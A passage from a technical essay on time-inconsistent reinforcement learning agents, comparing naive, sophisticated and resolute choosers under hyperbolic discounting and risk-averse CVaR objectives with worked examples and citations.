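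They reviewed eight algorithms in a popular software library and found that all eight left out the factor. Only one of the accompanying papers pointed this out. The theorem covers only the plain update, and several of the eight algorithms also reuse old data or add other terms, so they aren't all equivalent to it.

Later work makes the omission seem less serious. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues suggest in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) that training on late steps at full weight can act as an extra task that helps the network learn useful features. They restored the factor in PPO, a widely used algorithm, and found that the version without it did better on some tasks. In *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), Nota bounded the error by a multiple of 1 − γ. He also showed that slowly raising γ as the learning rate falls restores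 the usual guarantees of gradient ascent for the undiscounted total.

*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that training without the factor still converges to the optimal score if every state has its own parameters and any state can begin a run. Depending on the problem, it can converge faster than training with the factor.

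Training can still succeed because, under exponential discounting, restarting the clock doesn't change how the options rank. It only changes how much each step counts, which matters when several states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Under hyperbolic discounting, restarting the clock can change the ranking. Suppose a designer wants a resolute gym customer and uses the usual scheme, which credits each step with the return from that step onward, but with 1/(1 + t) as the discount. The trained customer would go home.

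### Local optima, unvisited states and missing clocks

Even with the right score, training may not find the best policy. One obstacle is that a state the policy stops visiting gives no training signal, as happens with the gym customer who starts at p = 0.2 and q = 0.1. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the slope for an action is proportional to how often the policy visits the state where the action is taken, just as the slope in q is proportional to p. The paper's convergence guarantee for projected gradient ascent depends on how well the starting states cover the states that an optimal policy visits. Without that coverage, the guarantee does not rule out a poor result. In one of the paper's examples, a long chain of states has a reward only at the far end. If an agent starts at the near end and usually takes a wrong action, the slopes shrink exponentially with the length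 of the chain, even though the policy is far from optimal.

Bhandari and Russo (2019) show in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that, for ordinary discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, coverage removes the bad stopping points as long as training can choose among all policies. Coverage also works in the gym example if some runs start with a membership and the clock at 1, and still use the front-desk weights. The slope in q is then positive even when p is 0, and training reaches the resolute plan from every starting point. If the engineer instead resets the clock to 0, as is normal at the start of a run, these runs push q down.

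The stopping point also depends on how the policy represents its probabilities. Most neural-network policies use a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that are always above 0. A softmax customer therefore always has some chance of buying, and with exact gradients it eventually reaches the resolute plan, though this can take a long time. If both probabilities start at 5%, the chance of buying falls to about 1 in 90,000 before the chance of exercising reaches one half. If a program estimates its gradients from a few thousand sampled runs, its samples would probably include no buyers for long stretches, and an engineer watching the score would conclude that training had finished.

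A policy may also be too limited to improve step by step. Bhandari and Russo describe an agent that can be on the left or the right. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right is free, and switching sides costs 2. If the agent is patient enough, it should always choose right. But suppose its policy has only one parameter, the chance of choosing right regardless of where it is. The agent could still always choose right by setting that chance to 1. If the chance starts small, however, raising it a little makes the agent switch back and forth more often, which increases the cost, so training settles on always choosing left.

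Limited policies can fail even when there is only one decision to make. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example in which the agent repeatedly faces the same choice and scores the options by a weighted sum of a few features. From some starting points, training never reaches the best option. But Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, prove fast convergence for policies of this general kind if the features can represent the values well enough and the score being optimized includes a bonus for randomness. The bonus changes the target slightly, so the guarantee is for the modified score.

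A policy that can't represent elapsed time may be unable to be resolute, as in the Delay problem. More training would not have helped there, because the resolute policy was not among the policies being searched. Adding the step number to the agent's observations makes that policy available.

### Whether a frozen policy can be resolute

Even if training goes well and the agent buys and exercises every time, one can object that it is not resolute, because it just looks up an entry that happens to be "exercise" and has no contrary preference to overcome.

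This seems right as a description of what happens inside the agent, but the comparison concerns behaviour. Anyone who knows the policy, the rewards and the discount function can check from outside whether the policy meets Skalse and Abate's definition of resoluteness. Their other definitions work in the same way, so a table that lists "buy" at the front desk and "go home" at the second decision is a naive policy, even though it involves no mistaken forecast.

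Skalse and Abate had good reason to define the types this way. They study how to infer people's preferences from their behavior, and a customer who exercises through willpower behaves just like one who exercises out of habit.

The reply gives up McClennen's aim of explaining why a person could have reason to keep to a plan, since a lookup table has no reasons. The behavioural definition also covers histories that no training run visits, so a trained policy can carry out the resolute plan in every run and still fail to meet the definition, because of bad entries that nobody has seen it use.

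### Fixed plans and unexpected events

Lesmana and Pun prefer plans that the agent will still endorse later to plans that are best only when judged from the start. This is partly because Bellman's method of working backward doesn't apply directly to a time-inconsistent objective judged from the start, and they know of no general replacement that stays manageable in a random environment.

This objection is weaker than it was. Scoring whole runs needs no backward recursion, and for discounting, Moghimi and colleagues recover a recursion by adding time to the state. In *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, Ko and Huh (2026) also abandon the recursion under non-exponential discounting and optimize the policy directly from simulated runs. In their tests, which included hyperbolic discounting, this was more accurate and stable than methods that rely on a critic, some of which diverged.

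Lesmana and Pun also argue that a plan made at the start can fit badly once events depart from what the agent expected, especially over a long horizon. Their example is an agent that learns while acting on someone's behalf, which they say should be open to re-evaluating its plan as the environment changes.

Skalse and Abate, however, define a policy as a function of the whole history, so it can already specify what to do in each case that might arise. Suppose one gym customer in ten hurts a knee after buying a membership, which raises the immediate loss from exercising from 16 to 40. By front-desk weights, exercising with the hurt knee is worth −20 + 10 = −10. The best policy from the start is to buy, then exercise if the knee is sound and go home if it is hurt, for an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. A resolute customer who hurts a knee therefore goes home by following the original policy,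 without reconsidering it.

This only covers events that training included. If the environment changes in a way that no training run simulated, the policy's entry may be badly wrong. The same is true of an equilibrium policy trained in advance. Lesmana and Pun say in a footnote that their robustness concerns the agent's own sources of inconsistency, not uncertainty about the outside world.

To guard against surprises, an agent needs to update its beliefs and replan, but it can do so without restarting its discounting. Suppose a customer with a membership learns that exercise will bring a benefit of only 12 instead of 30. With the front-desk weights, the rest of the plan is now worth −8 + 4 = −4, so the customer should leave. If the benefit is still 30, the rest of the plan is worth +2 and the customer should exercise, even though exercising looks unattractive when the discounting clock is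 reset to 0.

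## How the evaluator decides what kind of chooser a replanning agent is

Every replanning agent scores its available actions and takes the one with the highest score. What type of chooser it is depends on the evaluator that supplies the scores. For example, a customer who learns that exercise will bring less benefit, recalculates with the front-desk weights and then leaves is replanning but acts as a resolute chooser would, so replanning is not a separate type.

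An evaluator's score for an action depends on what the agent is assumed to do afterwards and on the point in time from which delays are measured. Neither appears in the planner's own code, so two agents can run the same planner and still be different kinds of chooser.

### Three evaluators at the gym

Skalse and Abate write the scores as three Q-functions. Let r be the immediate reward and s′ the next state, with Vₙ as before. With the missing weight on the immediate reward restored, the functions are

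Q_resolute(s, t, a) = the expected value of d(t)·r + the highest Vₜ₊₁(π, s′) that any policy π achieves

Q_naive(s, a) = the expected value of r + the highest V₁(π, s′) that any policy π achieves

Q_sophisticated(s, a) = the expected value of r + V₁(σ, s′), where σ is the sophisticated policy that gives tied actions equal probability.

The naive function is the resolute function with t fixed at 0. In the gym problem, going home scores 0 everywhere, and the other scores are as follows.

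| Evaluator | Buying at the front desk | Exercising with a membership | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1 + 2 = +1 | −16 + 15 = −1 | Buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | −1 + 0 = −1 | −16 + 15 = −1 | Goes home at once |
| Resolute | −1 + 2 = +1 | −8 + 10 = +2 | Buys, then exercises |

The naive and resolute evaluators give identical scores at the front desk, and the naive and sophisticated evaluators give identical scores when the customer has a membership. Someone who inspected the scores in only one state could mistake one type for another.

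An engineer can detect a naive evaluator by comparing its scores with the returns from actual runs. The evaluator scores buying at +1, but the run returns −1, and the gap stays until someone retrains the evaluator on such runs. The other two evaluators score buying correctly. The sophisticated one gives it −1, which is what the agent would get if it bought, and the resolute one gives it +1, which is what the agent gets.

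The training data largely settle which evaluator an engineer ends up with. Suppose the evaluator learns from the agent's own runs, with delays counted from the state it is scoring. If training settles down, the result is a sophisticated agent. If it learns instead from the best plan that a search can find from each state, the agent is naive. To get a resolute agent, the engineer has to weight rewards from the start of the run and give the evaluator the step number. (Some evaluators predict the whole spread of returns and not just the average, which matters for risk-averse objectives.)

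### An evaluator with a short view

A myopic planner adds up only the rewards within a fixed window. Skalse and Abate treat this cutoff as another discount function, with a weight of 1 up to some number of steps and 0 afterwards. The window moves forward with the agent, so a myopic planner can change its plan for the same reason the gym customer does.

Suppose the window covers two rewards. The first step is worth 0 whatever the agent does. After that, option x pays 1 and then 0, while option y pays 0 and then 5. At the start, the window covers the 0 and one reward after it, so x looks better, by 1 to 0. One step later, it covers both remaining rewards, and y looks better, by 5 to 1. An agent that replans switches to y and collects 5, while a resolute agent keeps to its first plan and collects 1.

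A window is normally a shortcut for saving computation, and the designer cares about the total reward, so an agent that resolutely keeps to x is keeping to a mistake. Choosing x would be right if the designer cared only about the first two rewards. The argument for keeping to a plan assumes that the agent's initial view was better than its later one, but here the later view is better because it takes more of the problem into account.

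Replanning with a short window doesn't always help. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, whose offer keeps improving, waits forever because it always assumes that it will collect at the next step. Correctly forecasting its own next choice would fix this without a longer window. If the agent knows that it will wait at the next step, it gains nothing within the window by waiting now, so it collects. An agent that forecasts correctly and doesn't randomize therefore never waits twice in a row, and collects the second offer at the latest.

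Engineers usually place a learned evaluator at the edge of the window to estimate the rewards beyond it. In the example with x and y, an accurate estimate would have credited y with its 5 from the start, so the planner would never have preferred x. But this evaluator, too, needs an assumption about later behaviour and a clock, so adding it brings back the choice among the three types.

### A game among successive selves

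The formula for the sophisticated score is circular, because the scores depend on the policy σ, and σ takes the actions with the highest scores. If the problem has a last decision, one can start there and work backward, since at that point there are no later choices to forecast.

The sophisticated policies are the equilibria of a game among the agent's successive selves. Each self moves once, knows what the later selves will do, and evaluates the rest of the run from the time of its own move.

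Even finding out what a given policy is worth takes more work than usual. In ordinary dynamic programming, the value at one step is the immediate reward plus the discounted value at the next step. The gym customer can't calculate this way. With a membership in hand, exercising is worth −1, but the front desk values the same exercise at +2. Lesmana and Pun therefore add a correction:

value now = immediate reward + next self's value − (next self's value of the later rewards − present self's value of the same rewards).

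For the policy of buying and exercising, this gives −1 + (−1) − (−1 − 2) = +1, the correct front-desk value. The method takes extra memory, because a program has to store how the agent would value later rewards from each earlier time and state at which the agent might evaluate them.

Lesmana and Pun's algorithm, backward policy iteration, uses these values to find an equilibrium:

1. Start with any policy.
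2. At the last decision, score every action. Change the policy only if some action scores strictly higher than the current one.
3. Move back one decision and do the same, assuming that the agent will follow the updated policy from then on. Continue to the first decision.
4. Repeat the whole sweep until nothing changes.

Suppose the gym customer starts with "buy, then exercise". The algorithm first compares exercising (−1) with leaving (0) and changes the second choice to leaving. Buying at the front desk is now worth −1, so the algorithm then changes the first choice to going home. The next sweep changes nothing. In general, if the algorithm always takes the best available action, one sweep finds an equilibrium and another confirms it.

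Standard policy iteration relies on the policy-improvement theorem, which guarantees that switching to actions that score higher under the current policy never lowers the value of any state. The gym customer's first change violates this guarantee. Leaving instead of exercising raises the value of holding a membership from −1 to 0 but lowers the policy's value at the front desk from +1 to −1. The usual proof assumes that a continuation that is better from the next state is also better from the present one. Lesmana and Pun cite a counterexample that Sobel published in 1982, in which this assumption fails for an objective that involves variance.

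An engineer who tracked the front-desk score would therefore see it fall from +1 to 0 over the whole sweep, although the algorithm was working correctly. Lesmana and Pun instead measure progress by comparing two policies at the latest decision where their values differ. They show that every sweep that changes the policy raises the value there. The algorithm can't return to a policy it has left, so if there are finitely many policies it must stop, and it stops only at an equilibrium.

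The rule about strictly higher scores matters when options tie. In the Crossroads problem, the agent is indifferent at the second choice, but its earlier self cares which option it will take there. If the algorithm switched between tied actions from sweep to sweep, it could keep upsetting earlier decisions and never stop. Keeping the old action prevents this, but then the starting policy determines the result. The algorithm ends with a policy worth 2/3 if it starts with one that waits at the second choice, and with a policy worth 1/2 if it starts with one that takes the 1.

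### The simulated investor

Lesmana and Pun tested a gradient-based version of their method on an investor who divides wealth between a safe and a risky asset 100 times over a year. The investor's objective is expected final wealth minus 0.6 times its variance, and the variance term makes this objective time-inconsistent. The safe asset returns 2% a year. The risky one has a volatility of 30% and an average return of +20% in one simulated market and −20% in the other.

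Training ran for 5,000 rounds of five simulated years each. The trained investor gained an average of 35% in the rising market, with a standard deviation of 50%, and 45% in the falling market, with a standard deviation of 60%. These numbers are large because the investor could borrow and sell short. With these settings, the equilibrium investor holds about 1.7 times the starting wealth in the risky asset when it is rising, and shorts about twice the starting wealth when it is falling. Average wealth settled after about 20 aggregated episodes, each covering 50 rounds, and the policy matched the known equilibrium after about 40.

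Lesmana and Pun made the method's task much easier by building the mathematical form of the solution into the evaluator and starting its parameters close to the correct values. They didn't compare the investor with a naive one or with one that keeps to the best initial plan. The experiment is good evidence that the method can find an equilibrium in a problem of this kind, but it provides no evidence about whether an investor should want one.

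### Learning from one's own behaviour

An agent can also become sophisticated by observing its own behaviour. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) studies agents that must decide when to stop, such as a casino gambler who may plan to leave after losses and stay after gains, and then do the reverse. A naive agent observes what it actually does at every point, chooses again on the assumption that it will later behave as it just observed, and repeats the process.

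If the problem lasts T periods, the agent becomes sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds. Its last real decision is correct from the start, because there is no later choice to forecast, and each round corrects at least one more decision, working backward. The gym customer needs one round. After it sees itself buy a membership and leave, it scores buying at −1 and goes home.

This is much like retraining an evaluator on the agent's latest runs. It takes more rounds than backward policy iteration takes sweeps, because each forecast is based on the agent's behaviour in the previous round, which the agent may be about to change. Real evaluators also lack data on situations the agent doesn't reach. The planner's changes can also make an evaluator wrong, a problem that belongs with agents that override a trained policy.

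When there is no last decision, the process may never settle. Suppose an agent can keep collecting a reward of 1 or set off toward a reward of 100, and whichever course it expects to take, the other looks better. If the agent follows the same rule at every visit, each round of retraining then reverses what it does.

In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) add a bonus for randomness, which makes the policy respond smoothly to small changes in the scores. They prove that a loop of this kind then converges exponentially fast to the only equilibrium if the agent discounts the future strongly enough. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting in which there is still only one equilibrium, but the loop ends up alternating between two other policies. Repeatedly retraining an evaluator on the agent's own behaviour may therefore fail to produce a sophisticated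 agent, even with perfect data.

*Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) develops a loop with the same aim for problems in continuous time with a fixed end date.

### Hyperbolic agents in deep reinforcement learning

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known hyperbolic agent with a neural network. The method keeps ordinary Q-learning, which relies on exponential discounting, by using the fact that the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + t) is the average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1. The network learns many Q-values at once, each with its own γ, and the agent acts on a weighted combination of them.

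For any fixed policy, averaging the exponential values in this way gives the hyperbolic value. But when an agent is choosing its policy, each Q-value depends on an assumption about the next action, and that assumption determines what kind of chooser the agent is.

Ordinary Q-learning computes each Q-value as if the agent will later take the action that is best by that Q-value's own γ. In the gym, it computes the Q-values with γ above 8/15 as if the customer will exercise, and the rest as if the customer will leave. The average Q-value of exercising with a membership is still −1, so the agent leaves. At the front desk, however, the average for buying is about +1.76, although no policy is worth more than +1 there. This happens because the average combines the returns of different policies, and the agent can follow only one of them.

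When the membership fee is 1, the agent with averaged Q-values buys and then leaves, as a naive chooser does, but the two behave differently when the fee is 2.5. At that fee, the best plan that includes buying is worth −0.5 at the front desk, so naive, sophisticated and resolute customers all go home. The agent with averaged Q-values scores buying at +0.26, so it pays the fee and leaves without exercising.

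If every Q-value were instead computed using the action that the combined score selects, buying would score −1 and the agent would be sophisticated. The agent would not be resolute in either case, because its policy depends only on the current state and the clock restarts at every step.

Other researchers disagree about how to classify the agent. Cao and Wang list it among methods that mainly aim at the plan that is best as judged from the start. Lesmana and Pun describe it as a collection of learners similar to Q-learning and say it is unknown in what sense its policy is optimal. The gym calculation supports Lesmana and Pun, as does the complaint by Moghimi and colleagues that the objective resets at every step.

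Fedus and colleagues' reason for hyperbolic discounting also seems to favour a resolute agent. Following Sozou (1998), they discount a reward for the risk that the agent won't survive to collect it. A known, constant risk leads to exponential discounting, while an unknown risk can lead to hyperbolic discounting. In their model, the environment draws this risk once, at the start of each run.

An agent that has survived for a while then has evidence that the risk is low. At the front desk, the chance of surviving one step is 1/2 and the chance of surviving two is 1/3, so a customer who has survived the first step should put the chance of surviving the second at (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Exercising is then worth −16 + (2/3)·30 = +4, the same score that Moghimi and colleagues' start-based method gives it. Restarting the clock resets the chance to 1/2, which ignores the evidence from having survived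 the first step.

Good results in games don't show what kind of chooser an agent is either. Fedus and colleagues found that learning over many horizons often improved Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, even without hyperbolic discounting, because the predictions were a useful additional training task.

### Objections to equilibrium among selves

Sophisticated choice can leave an agent worse off by its own standards at almost every point. Give the gym customer a free membership and three days on which to exercise, each with an immediate loss of 16 and a benefit of 30 the day after. On any given day, exercising is worth −1, whatever the customer does on the other days. The only sophisticated policy is never to exercise, which is worth 0. But exercising on all three days is worth about +3.2 on the first day and +1 on the second. Only on the third day is it worse than the equilibrium, at −1.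 (These values leave out any benefit already on its way from an earlier day.)

*Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (Zhang, 2023) removes even that exception by working in continuous time, where there is no last step. The agent chooses a number between −1 and 1 at every moment. The cost at each moment is the current choice times the total of all later choices, times a factor that alternates between 1 and 6. If the later total is positive, the agent does best to choose −1, and if it is negative, +1. Each choice therefore offsets the later total, and the only equilibrium is to choose 0 throughout, at a cost of 0. If the agent instead chooses +1 whenever the factor is 1 and −1 whenever it is 6, the remaining cost is below 0 at every moment before the end, and the total cost from the start is −1/32.

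In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't trust each other reach an equilibrium in which both do worse than they could. Zhang argues that a single agent has no reason to treat its future selves as opponents like these. He wants a strategy to be consistent over time and to leave no alternative that is better at every moment. Keeping to the best initial plan meets the second requirement but is usually inconsistent over time. An equilibrium is consistent, but another strategy can still be better at every moment. This can happen with naive choice too. In another of Zhang's examples, a different strategy gives a cost function a sixth lower than the naive one does at every moment before the end.

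Naive agents can nevertheless do better than sophisticated ones, as He and Zhou note in discussing people who take rewards too early. Suppose an agent with the gym customer's discounting may take one of four rewards: 16 now, 30 after one step, 50 after two or 95 after three. At the third offer, it will prefer 50 at once to 95 a step later, which is then worth 47.5. The sophisticated agent foresees this, so at the second offer it would compare 30 with 50/2 = 25 and take the 30. It foresees that too, so at the start it compares 16 with 30/2 = 15 and takes the 16.

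The naive agent waits at the first two offers because it wrongly expects to hold out for 95, and then takes the 50. Valued from the start, the 50 is worth 50/3 = 16.7, which is still better than 16, so the agent benefits from its mistake by not giving up early. A resolute agent would wait for the 95, which is worth 23.75 from the start.

The sophisticated agent can also do better than the naive one, as in the gym example. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) compares the two types in a control problem where the target depends on the state from which the agent evaluates its plan. The naive agent always treats its current state as the target for the rest of the run. Judged from the start, the sophisticated agent's equilibrium strategy has a strictly lower expected cost for every positive penalty, and its advantage grows with the penalty. Skalse and Abate doubt that the types can be ranked at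 all, as do He and Zhou.

Lesmana and Pun make the main defence of equilibrium, which is that only an equilibrium plan survives re-examination. The argument is strong for replanning agents. The customer with three days can't reach the +3.2 by reasoning more carefully, because an accurate evaluator will score exercising at −1 each morning. If the designer wants the customer to exercise, the evaluator has to keep measuring time from the first day.

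But the defence depends on what the agent compares when it re-examines a plan. An equilibrium remains stable when the agent considers changing only one action and takes the rest of its behaviour as given. If the customer could compare whole plans on the first morning, exercising on all three days would beat never exercising, 3.2 to 0. A replanner that chooses one action at a time never makes that comparison, but a designer deciding how to build the agent can.

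## Risk-averse objectives and the extra state that keeps a replanner to its plan

An agent whose score isn't a plain average can abandon its best plan even without discounting, as in the coin example. Designers can have good reason to use such scores. For example, a surgical robot that does well on average is unacceptable if its rare failures are fatal.

A popular risk-averse objective is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 10% level, CVaR is the average return over the worst 10% of runs. If an agent gets 0 in 5% of its runs and 10 in the rest, half of its worst 10% of runs return 0 and half return 10, so its CVaR at that level is 5. At the 100% level, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the level approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible return.

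*Static* CVaR applies this measure once, to the return of the whole run as seen from the start. *Dynamic* CVaR applies it at every step, to the scores already computed for later steps, so it can rank plans differently from static CVaR.

### A gamble that looks worse up close

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which an agent at state A can go left and get −4 for certain, or go right. Going right gives a 90% chance of getting 2 and otherwise leads to state B, where the agent chooses again. At B, going right gives 0 for certain, while going left gives a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

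| Plan | Possible returns from the start | CVaR at 10%, judged at A | CVaR at 10%, judged at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then left | −2 (1%), 1 (9%), 2 (90%) | 0.7 | −2 |
| Right, then right | 0 (10%), 2 (90%) | 0 | 0 |
| Left | −4 (100%) | −4 | never reaches B |

At A, the best plan is to go right and then left. If the agent reaches B and applies the same measure again, it prefers to go right.

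Viewed from A, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that reach B, so the gamble is valued at its average over all outcomes at B, which is 0.1·(−2) + 0.9·1 = 0.7. An agent that applies the 10% level afresh at B considers only the worst tenth of the runs that reach B, or 1% of all runs, and in those the gamble returns −2.

### Fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR

Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of using CVaR over a series of choices. In their *precommitted* version, the agent judges every choice by the CVaR of the whole run from A, so it goes right and then left. This is resolute choice rather than precommitment, because the agent could still go right at B.

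The *fixed* version applies the 10% level afresh in every state. As Gagne and Dayan describe it, the agent adopts the plan "right, then left" at A and drops it at B, which makes it a naive chooser. The mistake is harmless in this tree because going right at A is better than the −4 from going left, whether or not the agent keeps to its plan. But suppose going left at A gave a sure 0.5. The naive agent would turn this down because it expects 0.7 from its plan, but its actual behaviour would have a CVaR of 0. A sophisticated agent would foresee what it will do at B and take the 0.5.

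The *nested* version, dynamic CVaR, scores the options at B by their worst tenth, which gives −2 for left and 0 for right. It then treats the better score as if it were a payoff when it scores the options at A. The agent plans to go right twice, and does so. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same tree in terms of costs and find that the nested agent behaves this way at every level up to 30%.

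An agent with a nested objective never prefers to depart from its plan, so resolute, naive and sophisticated choosers make the same choices. But nesting changes the designer's original objective. Nested CVaR scores "right, then left" at −2, although the plan's worst tenth of runs averages 0.7.

The difference grows with the number of steps. Gagne and Dayan extend the tree so that, whatever the agent does at B, it has a 10% chance of moving to a state D. From D it has a 10% chance of moving to E, and at E a 10% chance of getting −5. From A, the probability of getting −5 is 1 in 10,000, which lowers the static CVaR of going right twice from 0 to −0.005. The nested calculation scores E by its worst tenth, which is −5. The worst tenth at D leads to E, so D also scores −5, and the same happens at B and at A. The nested agent therefore goes left and takes the sure −4.

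A designer who asked for protection against the worst tenth of runs would be unlikely to expect this. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) also gives an example in which dynamic CVaR is too optimistic about a policy's worst runs, so it isn't just a more cautious version of static CVaR.

Gagne and Dayan found no difference between the three versions when they fitted them to the choices of 792 people in a simpler two-step task. They therefore simulated a longer task, in which an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid. Leaving the grid on the right earns a reward of 3, leaving on the left brings a penalty of 2, and falling off the bottom brings a penalty of 15. Each move may knock the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so.

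At a level of 18%, the nested agent quits at once. The fixed agent heads for the goal but turns back if it gets knocked down. The precommitted agent keeps heading for the goal even from the bottom row, although it would quit if it had started there.

### Picking the best predicted CVaR at each step

*Distributional* reinforcement learning trains an evaluator to predict the full distribution of returns that may follow an action. Risk aversion then looks easy, because the agent can compute the CVaR of each prediction and take the action with the highest CVaR, as several well-known methods do.

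These methods update each prediction using the action the agent would choose in the next state. If learning converges, the agent is therefore a sophisticated chooser that evaluates its options by CVaR instead of discounted value.

Lim and Malik prove that the method can miss both the best static policy and the best dynamic one. They use a choice between a tiny sure payment and a gamble that pays 1 unless two bad events, each with probability p, occur in a row. For example, p could be 30%, the sure payment 0.01 and the CVaR level 20%.

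Suppose first that the agent must choose between the gamble and the payment at the start. The gamble pays 0 in 9% of runs, so its static CVaR is (0.20 − 0.09)/0.20 = 0.55. The method correctly predicts this distribution of payoffs and takes the gamble. Under dynamic CVaR, the gamble is worth 0, because each step has a 30% chance of bad luck, which is enough to fill the worst 20% of outcomes. The best policy under dynamic CVaR is therefore to take the payment of 0.01, and the method fails to find it.

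Now suppose the agent can take the payment only after the first piece of bad luck. The rest of the gamble then has a 30% chance of paying 0, so its CVaR is 0 and the method selects the payment of 0.01. This policy has a static CVaR of 0.01, whereas continuing to gamble would have given 0.55. This time the method finds the best dynamic policy but not the best static one.

With a small change to Gagne and Dayan's tree, the method follows neither the best static policy nor the best dynamic one. Suppose going left at A gives a reward of 2 with a probability of 90%, and otherwise leads to a draw that gives 1 with a probability of 90% and −4 with a probability of 10%. Going left then has a static CVaR of 0.5 and a dynamic CVaR of −4. The best static policy is still to go right and then left, with a value of 0.7, and the best dynamic policy is to go right twice, with a value of 0. Because the method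 would go right at B, it values going right at A at 0. This is less than the 0.5 for going left, so it goes left at A.

The loss can be large. In an example from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, an agent chooses twice between a sure −5 and a gamble that pays 100 with a probability of 90% and −10 otherwise. At the 10% level, the gamble looks worse than −5 at the second choice. Given that the agent will take the −5 there, the gamble also looks worse at the first choice, so the agent ends up with −10 for certain. If it gambled both times, its worst tenth of runs would average (0.01·(−20) + 0.09·90)/0.1 = 79. (The paper's table prints 7.9, which leaves out the division by 0.1.)

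Zhou and colleagues also prove that repeating the method's update need not lead to the best static score. Their fix is to learn a separate prediction for every history instead of every state, with each prediction covering the return of the whole run, including what the agent has already collected. This lets the agent follow the original plan, but the number of histories grows quickly with the length of a run.

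### Training on the worst runs

Policy-gradient training can aim at static CVaR directly. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, describe the standard procedure. A program collects N runs, finds the return q that marks off the worst fraction α, and estimates the gradient as

1/(αN) · the sum, over runs with R ≤ q, of (R − q) · [∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …],

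where R is a run's return. The bracket is the same as in ordinary training. Every run below q makes its own actions less likely, in proportion to how far it falls short, and the program ignores all the other runs.

This procedure scores whole runs from the start, so its target is the resolute plan. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that their version reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, but the policy at that point need not be the best one.

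In the original tree, suppose an untrained policy goes left at A in half of its runs. Every run in the worst tenth then returns −4, so q is also −4 and R − q is 0 for all of them. The gradient is therefore zero, and the policy stays at −4 even though 0.7 is achievable. The same thing happens whenever the policy goes left at A in more than 10% of its runs.

Luo and colleagues discuss this flat-tail problem and describe an earlier remedy, which starts training at a level near 100% and gradually lowers it. Their own method mixes in a second policy trained for the average return. In the tree, that policy would go right at A, and once it had enough weight in the mixture, the −4s would no longer fill the worst tenth.

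Even a perfect search can miss the best plan if the policy can depend only on the current state. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble between 0 and 10. Its score is the CVaR of the total at the 60% level.

- Always taking the 4 scores 5.67.
- Always gambling scores 5.83.
- Gambling after a 0 and taking the 4 after a 10 scores 6.5.

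A policy that doesn't know the first payout can't follow the third plan, and no random mixture of the first two plans scores above 5.83. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) observe that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies with this limitation. Yu and colleagues' method is one of those methods.

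### A threshold that moves with the rewards

The agent with two payouts doesn't need its whole history. It needs to know how much it has collected so far. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), show that for static CVaR a running total is enough. They work with costs, but the method is the same for rewards. It rests on another way of writing CVaR:

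CVaR of G at level α = the maximum over s of s − (1/α) · E[max(s − G, 0)].

Here s is a threshold, and max(s − G, 0) is the *shortfall*, the amount by which a return G falls below s. The best threshold is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α. For "right, then left" in the original tree, s = 1 gives 1 − 10·(0.01·3) = 0.7.

Once the threshold s is fixed, the agent only has to minimize an expected shortfall. The shortfall is a fixed function of the whole run, so the earlier proof applies as long as the agent remembers how much of the threshold it still has to cover. When the agent collects a reward r, this remaining threshold changes from s to (s − r)/γ, where γ is the discount factor per step.

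The full method has three steps.

1. Add the remaining threshold to the state, and use ordinary backward planning to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall from every combination of situation and threshold.
2. At the start of the run, choose the threshold that makes the formula for CVaR largest.
3. Act, updating the threshold after every reward.

In the tree, the agent starts with a threshold of 1, which is unchanged at B because the agent has received nothing on the way. Going left has an expected shortfall of 0.1·3 = 0.3, and going right has a shortfall of 1. The agent compares its options afresh at B and goes left, as the plan from A requires.

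In the problem with two payouts, the best starting threshold is 14. After a payout of 0, the agent still has 14 to cover. The sure 4 leaves a shortfall of 10, while the gamble leaves 14 or 4, for an average of 9, so the agent gambles. After a payout of 10, it has 4 left to cover. The sure 4 leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 2, so the agent takes the sure 4.

A planner with this extra state replans at every step and still carries out the plan that was best at the start. Whatever resolve it has lies in step 2, because it chooses the threshold once and then only updates it. An agent that chose a new threshold at B to maximize its CVaR at the 10% level would set it to 0, where going right leaves no shortfall, and would be back to fixed CVaR. (Programs for games with hidden information use a similar device when they re-solve part of a game, and carry over the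 values that the original strategy promised to the opponent.)

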